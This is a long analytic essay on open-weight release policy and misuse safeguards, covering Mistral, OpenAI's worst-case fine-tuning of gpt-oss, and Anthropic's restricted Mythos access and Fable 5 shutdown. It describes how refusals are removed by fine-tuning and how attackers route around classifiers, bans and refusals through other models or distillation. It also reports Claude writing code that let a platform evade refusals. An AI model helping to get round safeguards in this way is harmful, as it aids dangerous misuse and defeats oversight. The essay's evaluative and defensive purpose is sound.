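Mistral has never released the weights of all its models. In March 2026 it described a new small open model as continuing a "commitment to open, accessible, and customizable AI" (Mistral, 2026), but it had kept the weights of an earlier model, Medium 3, private. Willison (2025) pointed out that customers could still run Medium 3 on their own computers with as few as four graphics processors. A bank could therefore keep its data in-house and control its own system, even though the weights were not public.

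Customer control does not require published weights, but publishing them adds protection against being cut off. In Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, argues that it is much harder to cut off access to a model once copies of its weights are all over the internet. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder and the chief scientist, adds that some customers could not use closed models for cyber defence because developers gave them little or no access.

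Critics of open release fear that nobody can recall a published model, which is Mistral's reason for publishing. The 2026 export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline is good evidence for Stock's worry about losing access. But nobody can recall a published model from an attacker either, and Stock's defence of giving such tools to everyone depends on defenders gaining more from them than attackers do.

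Mistral also offers independence from the United States and China. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the European Union has 5 or 6 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, against about 75 percent in the United States, and warns that relying on Chinese open models would replace one dependency with another. I think that warning is only partly right, because DeepSeek cannot withdraw a model that a French hospital has already downloaded. Stock's argument applies equally to DeepSeek's weights and Mistral's. The hospital would still depend on China for the next version, and on DeepSeek's honesty about how it trained this one. A European supplier helps with those problems if it can keep up. The Centre put Mistral 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, in an assessment that does not cover its newest model.

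Independence also sells. Mistral signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January 2026 and raised 3 billion euros in September.

### Large 4: a hosted preview, then the weights

Mistral made its previous flagship, Large 3, available for download under a standard open licence on the day it announced the model. It released Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, in steps. On 6 October 2026 it offered a preview on its hosted service, where it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests. It also planned a private service through which selected cybersecurity firms and state authorities could examine the model's cyber abilities more closely before the public release. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days after the date Journal du Net had given but before the end of the month, as Mistral had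 promised.

Safety was part of the plan, but I doubt it explains the order of release. The private testing had a security purpose. Mistral was also still training the model and expected the downloadable version to score better. It told developers about a half-price offer for the first two weeks and said the weights were "coming soon", without giving safety as a reason for the wait. Above all, Mistral had announced the release date before its partners could report anything, and it named no finding that would have made it hold the weights back. The preview could still help, since three weeks of monitored use can show a developer where its model's refusals fail while there is still time to improve them.

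Mistral is more open about danger than its reputation suggests. It concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. It reports that in its own tests the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it has measured for an open model. About 34 in every 1,000 such requests were therefore not refused, and someone with a downloaded copy can keep trying.

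A high refusal rate also conflicts with the promise of unlimited defensive use. A security team testing its own network makes many of the same requests as an intruder, and Mistral says its safeguards distinguish the two kinds of work. Mistral combines its open release with restricted access by providing a specialised version of the model to some partners, including Orange Cyberdefense.

The licence for Large 4 allows commercial use and further training, but a company that wants to sell access to the model needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Mistral uses this requirement to deter rival hosts, as DeepSeek tries to do with low prices.

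There is less outside evidence on Mistral's safety than on DeepSeek's. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security tools, tested two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which handle images and text, with adversarial prompts. It reported that they were 18 to 40 times as likely as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That ratio doesn't show whether the answers would have helped anybody. A few months later Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published a framework for filtering inputs but no testing of dangerous capabilities. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists no paper or datasheet for Large 3. Mistral says that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities.

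### Should the deployer be responsible?

Both companies have relied on the idea that the deployer, meaning whoever puts a model to use, is mainly responsible for preventing harm. When Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it said that the chat version had no moderation mechanism and that it hoped to work with the community on guardrails. Two months later, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying models. DeepSeek's advice to install filters rests on a similar view. So does the model card on NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* page, which tells companies that build the model into a product to do additional testing for their own use.

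There is a good argument for letting deployers decide what a model should refuse. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on who asks and why, and the developer of a general model knows neither. A pharmacy that builds an assistant for its staff knows that they need to ask about lethal doses, while a homework service for children knows that its users don't. Any single rule that the developer trained into the weights would be wrong for one of them. The deployer can also add filters, check identities and have a person review doubtful cases, all of which work better than a refusal that a user can talk their way around.

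But the argument holds only if the deployer wants to prevent harm. A criminal who downloads a model is its deployer, and telling him to install a risk control system is useless because he intends the harm. Responsibility for accidents and for misuse by a business's customers can sensibly rest with the deployer. But when someone deliberately misuses downloaded weights, only the developer could have prevented the harm, and only before release.

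Testing a model for hidden weaknesses is also hard for honest deployers, because it takes expertise and money. Thousands of small companies would have to repeat work that the developer could do once. They could share results, and large hosting companies could do some of the testing for them, but a hospital's IT department is unlikely to discover that its new model obeys instructions hidden in an email.

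A defender of the deployer view can reply that developers can do little to stop criminals. If fine-tuning removes every safeguard, a duty to prevent deliberate misuse amounts to a duty not to publish. That seems correct to me for a sufficiently dangerous model. It also explains why the deployer view is so convenient for a company that wants to publish everything.

### What the thin record leaves open

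Neither company says what would make it withhold a model's weights because of their danger. That silence has at least three possible explanations.

DeepSeek and Mistral may not be worried about catastrophic misuse. This now looks unlikely for Mistral, at least for cyberattacks, since it admits the danger and trains its models against it. DeepSeek's researchers worry about explosives, which can do serious harm but far less than a pandemic. Nothing Liang is reported to have said shows concern about harm on a larger scale. DeepSeek may be indifferent, or it may judge that today's models cannot do that much damage. That view would be defensible for R1 in early 2025, but harder to defend for each stronger model.

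DeepSeek and Mistral may be worried about the risks and deal with them in private. DeepSeek's reported unpublished tests and Mistral's dealings with state authorities suggest this. Private testing has advantages, because a detailed account of what a model can do for attackers would be useful to them. But a test protects the public only if a bad result changes the release, and Liang's reported refusal to keep a stronger model in-house would leave DeepSeek very little room to respond to a bad result.

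Or they may believe that safety is the job of whoever deploys the model. Of the three explanations, this one has the most direct support, since it matches Mistral's early statements, DeepSeek's advice to other developers and the filters both companies run on their own services, where they are the deployers. It does not exclude the other two, because a company can sincerely believe this about customer-service bots without having considered how it applies to a terrorist.

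Mistral's recent conduct suggests that it no longer holds its 2023 view that safety is entirely up to deployers. It now boasts of its model's refusals and has signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's position is less clear. Without helping attackers, the company could clarify it by saying whether it tests for dangerous abilities before releasing weights and who in the company can stop a release.

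## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a closed developer prepares an open release

DeepSeek and Mistral have not said what would make them withhold a model's weights. OpenAI, which earns its money from closed models, partly explained what would make it do so in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in almost six years. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could, then compared the result with one of the company's risk thresholds.

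### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI had hesitated over an open release before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then published larger and larger versions, and released the full weights in November. Afterwards it kept the weights of its language models private and sold access to them.

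On 31 March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an open-weight reasoning model within the year, ActuIA reported. He then postponed it twice. He attributed the June delay to an "unexpected and quite amazing" research result rather than to safety, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he announced that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and could not say how long they would take. He explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", Gizmodo reported. Aidan Clark, who worked on the model, also wrote that "this one can’t be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

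In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI had to return everyone to the previous version.

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor, while the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" but was still keeping its most valuable technology to itself. On general tests the larger model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's lesser closed models. OpenAI had therefore published a model a step behind its best, a policy Meta adopted a year later. Because this policy both limits danger and protects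 revenue, it is weak evidence of which mattered more.

### The worst-case test

Refusal tests like DeepSeek's don't measure how an attacker could alter the model afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured what gpt-oss-120b could do if a determined attacker altered it. The researchers all worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could use further training to bring the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cyberattack, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can already do in biology. High is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards making a known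 biological threat. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but OpenAI left this category out of the further-training question because gpt-oss was far below the threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The attacker's budget could be large enough to cover that, so he mainly lacks OpenAI's expertise. The researchers played the attacker using OpenAI's own training software, which few real attackers could match.

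OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it further in biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and in cyberattack, using 264 hacking puzzles. The company published an outline of the method but did not release the resulting models.

### What the test found

Most of the biology tests used harmless questions to measure skills that a weapon-maker would need, such as spotting the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Questions that are already online can inflate a model's score, so scientists with doctorates wrote 52 unpublished procedures from their own lab work and planted errors for the model to explain.

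The altered model was stronger on written knowledge than on practical problems. On long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, it beat the researchers' estimate of expert performance, whereas the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. On both tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, the altered model scored below the experts, as did every other model OpenAI tried.

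Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from a hosted model by tricking it. They found gpt-oss one point ahead on one biology test and behind on the others. In the model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss, o3 leads on that test too. The one-point lead is probably noise, since it reversed between two versions of the same model.

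SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than an updated DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It matched or slightly outperformed open models in general.

Extra training improved the model's cyberattack skills much less. On professional-level hacking puzzles the improvement was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. The researchers also ran five simulated break-ins, each requiring several linked steps inside a realistic network. No model completed one unaided. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning approaches that were working, and had little to do with hacking itself.

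Repeated attempts could partly make up for a lack of skill. The researchers estimated that an attacker who let the model try each professional puzzle 367 times would solve three-quarters of them. They thought so many attempts would deter an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not a well-funded group searching published code for flaws on its own machines.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even determined further training had not brought gpt-oss to the High level in either field. OpenAI also decided that the release would not significantly advance the biological capability of open models, because an existing open model scored nearly as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues allowed, however, that the release might add a small amount of capability.

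Much of this reasoning depends on o3. If o3 is below High and gpt-oss is no better than o3, gpt-oss is below High as well. The inference is reasonable, but a model about as capable as o3 was not far below the High threshold, since OpenAI had already begun in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, as High in biology. OpenAI could add safeguards to ChatGPT Agent after launch but not to gpt-oss.

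### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to criticise the method. It gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the data and an hour to question its researchers. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as most urgent. It added training material on laboratory errors and replaced an outdated virology test. The review also led to the test built from unpublished procedures.

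A reviewer recommended testing what an attacker could do with closed and open models together. Such an attacker could ask a stronger closed model for most of what he needs and turn to the open one only when the closed one refuses. OpenAI rejected the recommendation because its closed models already answered nearly all the test questions, which were harmless stand-ins, so the result would have shown little about real malicious requests. That objection is fair, but it means OpenAI never measured what may be the main contribution of a middling open model, supplying the answers that better models withhold.

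METR (2025), which made 17 recommendations of its own, explains that OpenAI would also consider only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. This ruled out suggestions that needed months of laboratory work. METR examined whether the method could answer the question about fine-tuning, but did not assess the decision to release.

### What a failed attempt proves

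OpenAI's test has one great advantage over counting refusals. If a model is too weak to do serious harm even with every safeguard removed, it does not matter how easily someone can remove them, and the developer does not have to rely on a licence, a filter or users' good intentions. A high refusal rate, such as Mistral's for Large 4, cannot establish that a model would be safe without its safeguards.

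The conclusion holds only if nobody later makes the model more dangerous than the developer did. Reaching the threshold would show that the model is dangerous, but falling short may only mean that the researchers didn't try hard enough or tried the wrong things. Wallace and colleagues list several possible weaknesses in their attempt. They used fairly little training data, and it included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic, and other researchers have had better results by splitting a task among several cooperating AI agents. They also did not try teaching the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had removed from its original training data.

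The test's result may also become outdated. The weights that people downloaded in August 2025 will not change, but training methods and the tools around a model keep improving, and the price of computing keeps falling. An attack that OpenAI could not carry out in 2025 might be routine in 2028. OpenAI can repeat the test every year, but if the result changes, it can only warn people.

OpenAI also had little incentive to find another way to make the model dangerous, since it had already announced the release and postponed it twice. There is no sign that it held back, and its use of its best training software suggests a serious effort. Still, outsiders had to take the quality of that effort largely on trust, because SecureBio ran tests on the altered model but OpenAI did all the altering. The results would be more convincing if an independent team had the weights, a budget and several months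 to compete with the developer's own researchers.

In OpenAI's defence, its researchers were far better equipped than the novices the biology threshold is about. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their datasets took more expertise than that. Anyone who could train a model better than OpenAI probably doesn't need gpt-oss. This defence was strong in August 2025, but it weakens as the necessary skills and software spread, and AI models that are good at programming will help to spread them.

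*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI safety researchers, calls it "unclear how to rigorously estimate" the worst behaviour of a model that people can alter.

### A comparison that loosens over time

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on which other open models are available, so it can fall without any change to the model, as happened with gpt-oss. At first OpenAI's researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with the updated DeepSeek R1, which scored some way behind it in SecureBio's tests. Partway through, two other Chinese developers published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found that they had caught up in biology, which supported its conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

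The researchers altered gpt-oss but not the rival models, and they say this understates what an attacker could get out of the rivals. In this respect, the comparison if anything overstates the difference that gpt-oss would make.

But the baseline rises even when measurements are accurate. By the time of a later survey, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and the next developer can cite it as a baseline, just as OpenAI cited Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues recognise that risk can build up from one release to the next, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

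OpenAI's other question sets an absolute limit, because the High threshold does not move when a competitor publishes a model. This is the best feature of the design, since rivals' models should not matter if a model can reach High after further training. It is uncertain whether the limit would hold, because gpt-oss passed on both questions and OpenAI did not have to choose between them. The hard case would be a model that crosses High after a rival has already published one that does. The low marginal risk would then be a reason to release the model, but the threshold would forbid it. Williams and colleagues also found that OpenAI is one of the developers whose framework allows for comparison with competitors.

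Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. They wrote that safe releases would then need new methods, including ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks, along with better defences in society against biological and cyber threats.

### Safeguards that survive release

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information but doesn't remove it. Developers have therefore looked for safeguards that limit what information the model contains, and the most promising is filtering the training data. If that data includes nothing about growing a dangerous pathogen, an attacker has to teach the model the subject and cannot just remove its refusals.

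The method has worked in research. According to the Singapore Consensus, filtering out text about biological hazards made one model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as methods applied after the main training did. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. Five of them worked on the filtering study, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

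OpenAI's own attempt was less successful. The company reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which matches it on general tests and was trained without the cut. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have lagged in biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because it may mean that an attacker would gain little by restoring the missing data, though they did not test this.

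The two results may differ because of how much the developers removed, since a model trained on half as much biology still sees a great deal of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effects of filtering out a whole field can last, while the effects of filtering out narrow scientific topics or general attitudes, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests, do not. But developers are reluctant to remove whole fields, because hospitals and drug researchers want a model that knows biology, and the knowledge needed to attack a computer system is largely the same as the knowledge needed to defend it.

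Even better filters would also not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it after training. In the same study, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a relevant text. This matters more each year because models increasingly search the web for themselves. A model's lack of knowledge probably still slows an attacker down, because experts search better than beginners and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test with large models.

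Other researchers train finished models to resist alteration, with poor results so far. Designers often report that a defence survives thousands of rounds of hostile training, but when outsiders attack these defences, the best hold for only a few hundred. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Even if a model resists thousands of rounds, an attacker with suitable data may need only minutes and tens of dollars to alter it.

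A staged release also lets a developer watch how people use a model before publishing the weights. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2, a far weaker model, but it documented no staged release for gpt-oss and relied on its tests instead.

Some of OpenAI's precautions help only honest users. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look harmless, because models trained that way can learn to hide misconduct. A company that runs gpt-oss can therefore monitor the reasoning for it. The company gets less protection from users who try to override its instructions, which gpt-oss-120b resisted 78 percent of the time in one test, compared with 92 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI suggests that developers could train the model further to make it more robust.

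### How many developers run such tests

Casper and colleagues also surveyed what developers report about their own safeguards. They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads by 15 October 2025, among those that had released a model that year. They then checked the documentation of each one's most popular 2025 model for five kinds of safeguard.

Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. Some of those six described the data for later training rather than the filtering of the original text, which is the step whose effects seem to last. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after hostile alteration. None of the ten mentioned training a model to resist alteration, releasing it in stages or tracing where copies go. The documents for DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these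 five measures. The survey also covered image and video generators that people use to make deepfakes, and none of their developers reported testing them after hostile alteration.

The survey notes that a developer may do things it does not document, and DeepSeek's reported private tests are a possible example. It also favours popular models over the most dangerous ones, and it is dated, because Z.ai has since published GLM-5.3 in stages, with outside tests. Still, it shows that in the autumn of 2025 testing for dangerous alteration was one company's practice rather than an industry norm.

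Cost does not fully explain this. An organisation that can train a leading model has the staff and software to train it a little further, and the attack on gpt-oss took little work beyond what OpenAI had already done. Developers that lack specialists in biology or computer security can hire outside testers. The prospect of an awkward result is probably the stronger deterrent. A closed developer that finds a dangerous ability can add filters and still sell the model, but a company whose whole strategy is to publish weights would have to withhold them or publish them knowing what it had found.

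The developers with the most at stake are also the least specific about the attackers they fear. Zhang compared how twelve developers with published safety frameworks describe possible attackers. Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, was unusually precise, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars. At least three of the others described no attacker at all, and the major open developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely disclosed nothing about attackers. Without such a description, a developer that ran a worst-case test could not say what kind of attacker the test represented.

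## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access as a safeguard

OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that even hostile training would leave the model below OpenAI's threshold for severe risk. Anthropic could not reach the same conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it found to be better than all but the most skilled people at discovering and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave access only to organisations that would use it for defence.

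### Who got access, and what they found

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million of free use.

If defenders search their software first with the best available tool, an attacker who later gets an equally good one will find fewer flaws. Anthropic expected other companies to build comparable models before long, so it was trying to gain time for defenders.

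The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Developers have since repaired both flaws.

On 22 May the company published a progress report under the same title, *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 400 such flaws in its own systems. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

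Outsiders can check only part of this. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Six independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic gives no such breakdown for the partners' 10,000 flaws.

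Some security specialists doubt that the model was so exceptional. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without it, and that Aisle, a security firm, claims its own AI tools beat Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells a rival product. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since partners pay for the model once their free use runs out and calling a product too dangerous to sell is good advertising, although it also turned away many customers who would have paid.

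OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of approved users can use the full cyber features. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. The main difference is that OpenAI put a limited version of Astra on general sale, while Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public.

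Anthropic soon moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement. On 9 June it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with heavy safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such models to the public. It had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have improved quickly, but outsiders had little time to check.

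### Noticing misuse and closing accounts

The case for restricted access is that a developer can correct its mistakes after release by monitoring use, closing accounts, updating safeguards and, if those measures fail, withdrawing the model. Events in 2026 tested all four powers on Anthropic's models.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists had used its models for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries and the details of most of the biological agents.

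In the first case, in May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread and escape the immune system. Because the work would take place at a military institute, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not do business. The platform disguised their location and used a service that kept no record of their requests.

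Monitoring worked in this case, though the platform had hidden much of what its users did. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers block such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher had to use its weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical.

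The other three cases are less reassuring. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application concerned the genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They also let through most of the work on venoms and toxins in the last two cases. This was because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

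A stricter filter would block useful medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from components of snake venom. Because a classifier cannot reliably tell a user's intent, Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. This applies the Glasswing approach to biology, and it would shut out good scientists who lack a recognised institution or live in the wrong country.

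Closing accounts had mixed results. Anthropic banned everyone it could link to the chikungunya platform and helped take down the networks that connected it, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks he was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and he had changed it to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude had written much of the code for this change because the operator presented it as a way around excessive refusals.

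Anthropic (2026) says it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year. Bans on this scale show that the company enforces its rules, but also that people can easily open new accounts. Replacing a banned account takes time and money, which may stop less determined abusers. Bans work better when access is restricted, because an organisation removed from Glasswing cannot quickly rejoin under a false name.

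Anthropic reports no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of unauthorised copying. That fits the view that stronger safeguards work, but Fable 5 was available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

### Updating and withdrawing Fable 5

Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 three days after launching it. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials that his researchers had used a series of prompts to get information useful for cyberattacks from the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic, citing national security.

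The order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

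Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models, several found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7, an open model from China. If that is right, the shutdown removed almost no danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

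The company then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick confirmed the decision.

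Anthropic changed a safeguard for every user within three weeks, which is good evidence that a closed developer can update its safeguards quickly. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless so that they catch more harmful ones. These errors also hinder defenders, as happened during a real attack in July.

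Withdrawal also worked within hours, but Anthropic did not choose it, and the order cut off defenders using Mythos 5 along with everyone else. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June. Anthropic supports a legal power for governments to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts, and it said this order did not meet that standard. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that the shutdown had made businesses doubt whether they could rely on American AI, which created an opportunity for Chinese rivals such as the open model GLM-5.2.

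### What access control cannot reach

When a developer closes an account, the user can still turn to other developers' models. When Claude refused a question, the chikungunya platform sent it to other models. According to Anthropic, staff at Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable 5's cyber skills by distillation but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says they then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. Even if a developer protects its own model, the danger can remain if a comparable model is easier to abuse.

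Distillation also lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, and a model trained this way may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which it accuses of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind them. But Anthropic says all the attempts targeted its publicly available models rather than Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. That fits with restricted access working, since a rival cannot copy answers from a model it cannot query.

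Vetting customers does not stop somebody who steals their credentials. In one of the criminal cases in the September report, hackers stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, subject to entry requirements, and each new member is another place where a key could leak. Theft of the model's weights would be worse, because the thief would not need an account. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case of this.

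Restricted access also leaves outsiders dependent on what the developer tells them. Anthropic chose the partners, counted the flaws and decided which cases of misuse to publish. When Anthropic and the government disagreed about Fable 5, almost nobody else had the evidence to say who was right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, independently tested Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Such tests can confirm that a model is powerful, but they cannot show whether its developer notices most of the misuse.

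### How long is the head start?

Other developers eventually match a restricted model's capabilities, and some of them publish their weights. Glasswing therefore gives defenders these capabilities for a period before most attackers have them. The length of that period depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

Several organisations have measured that gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated break-ins, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the strongest open model when it appeared in June 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into indexes. Its *Open-weight models* estimates the gap in cyber skills, and it has a separate estimate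 for general ability.

| Who measured | What they measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber skills of open models released January–September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3, announced August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

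Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The head start would have ended in early August if the gap was four months, and would end in early November if it was seven.

The shorter figure looks wrong for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of about January or February, before Mythos Preview. In July the two government institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest closed models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step break-in on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. AISI had warned that the gap it had measured did not predict how soon open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made.

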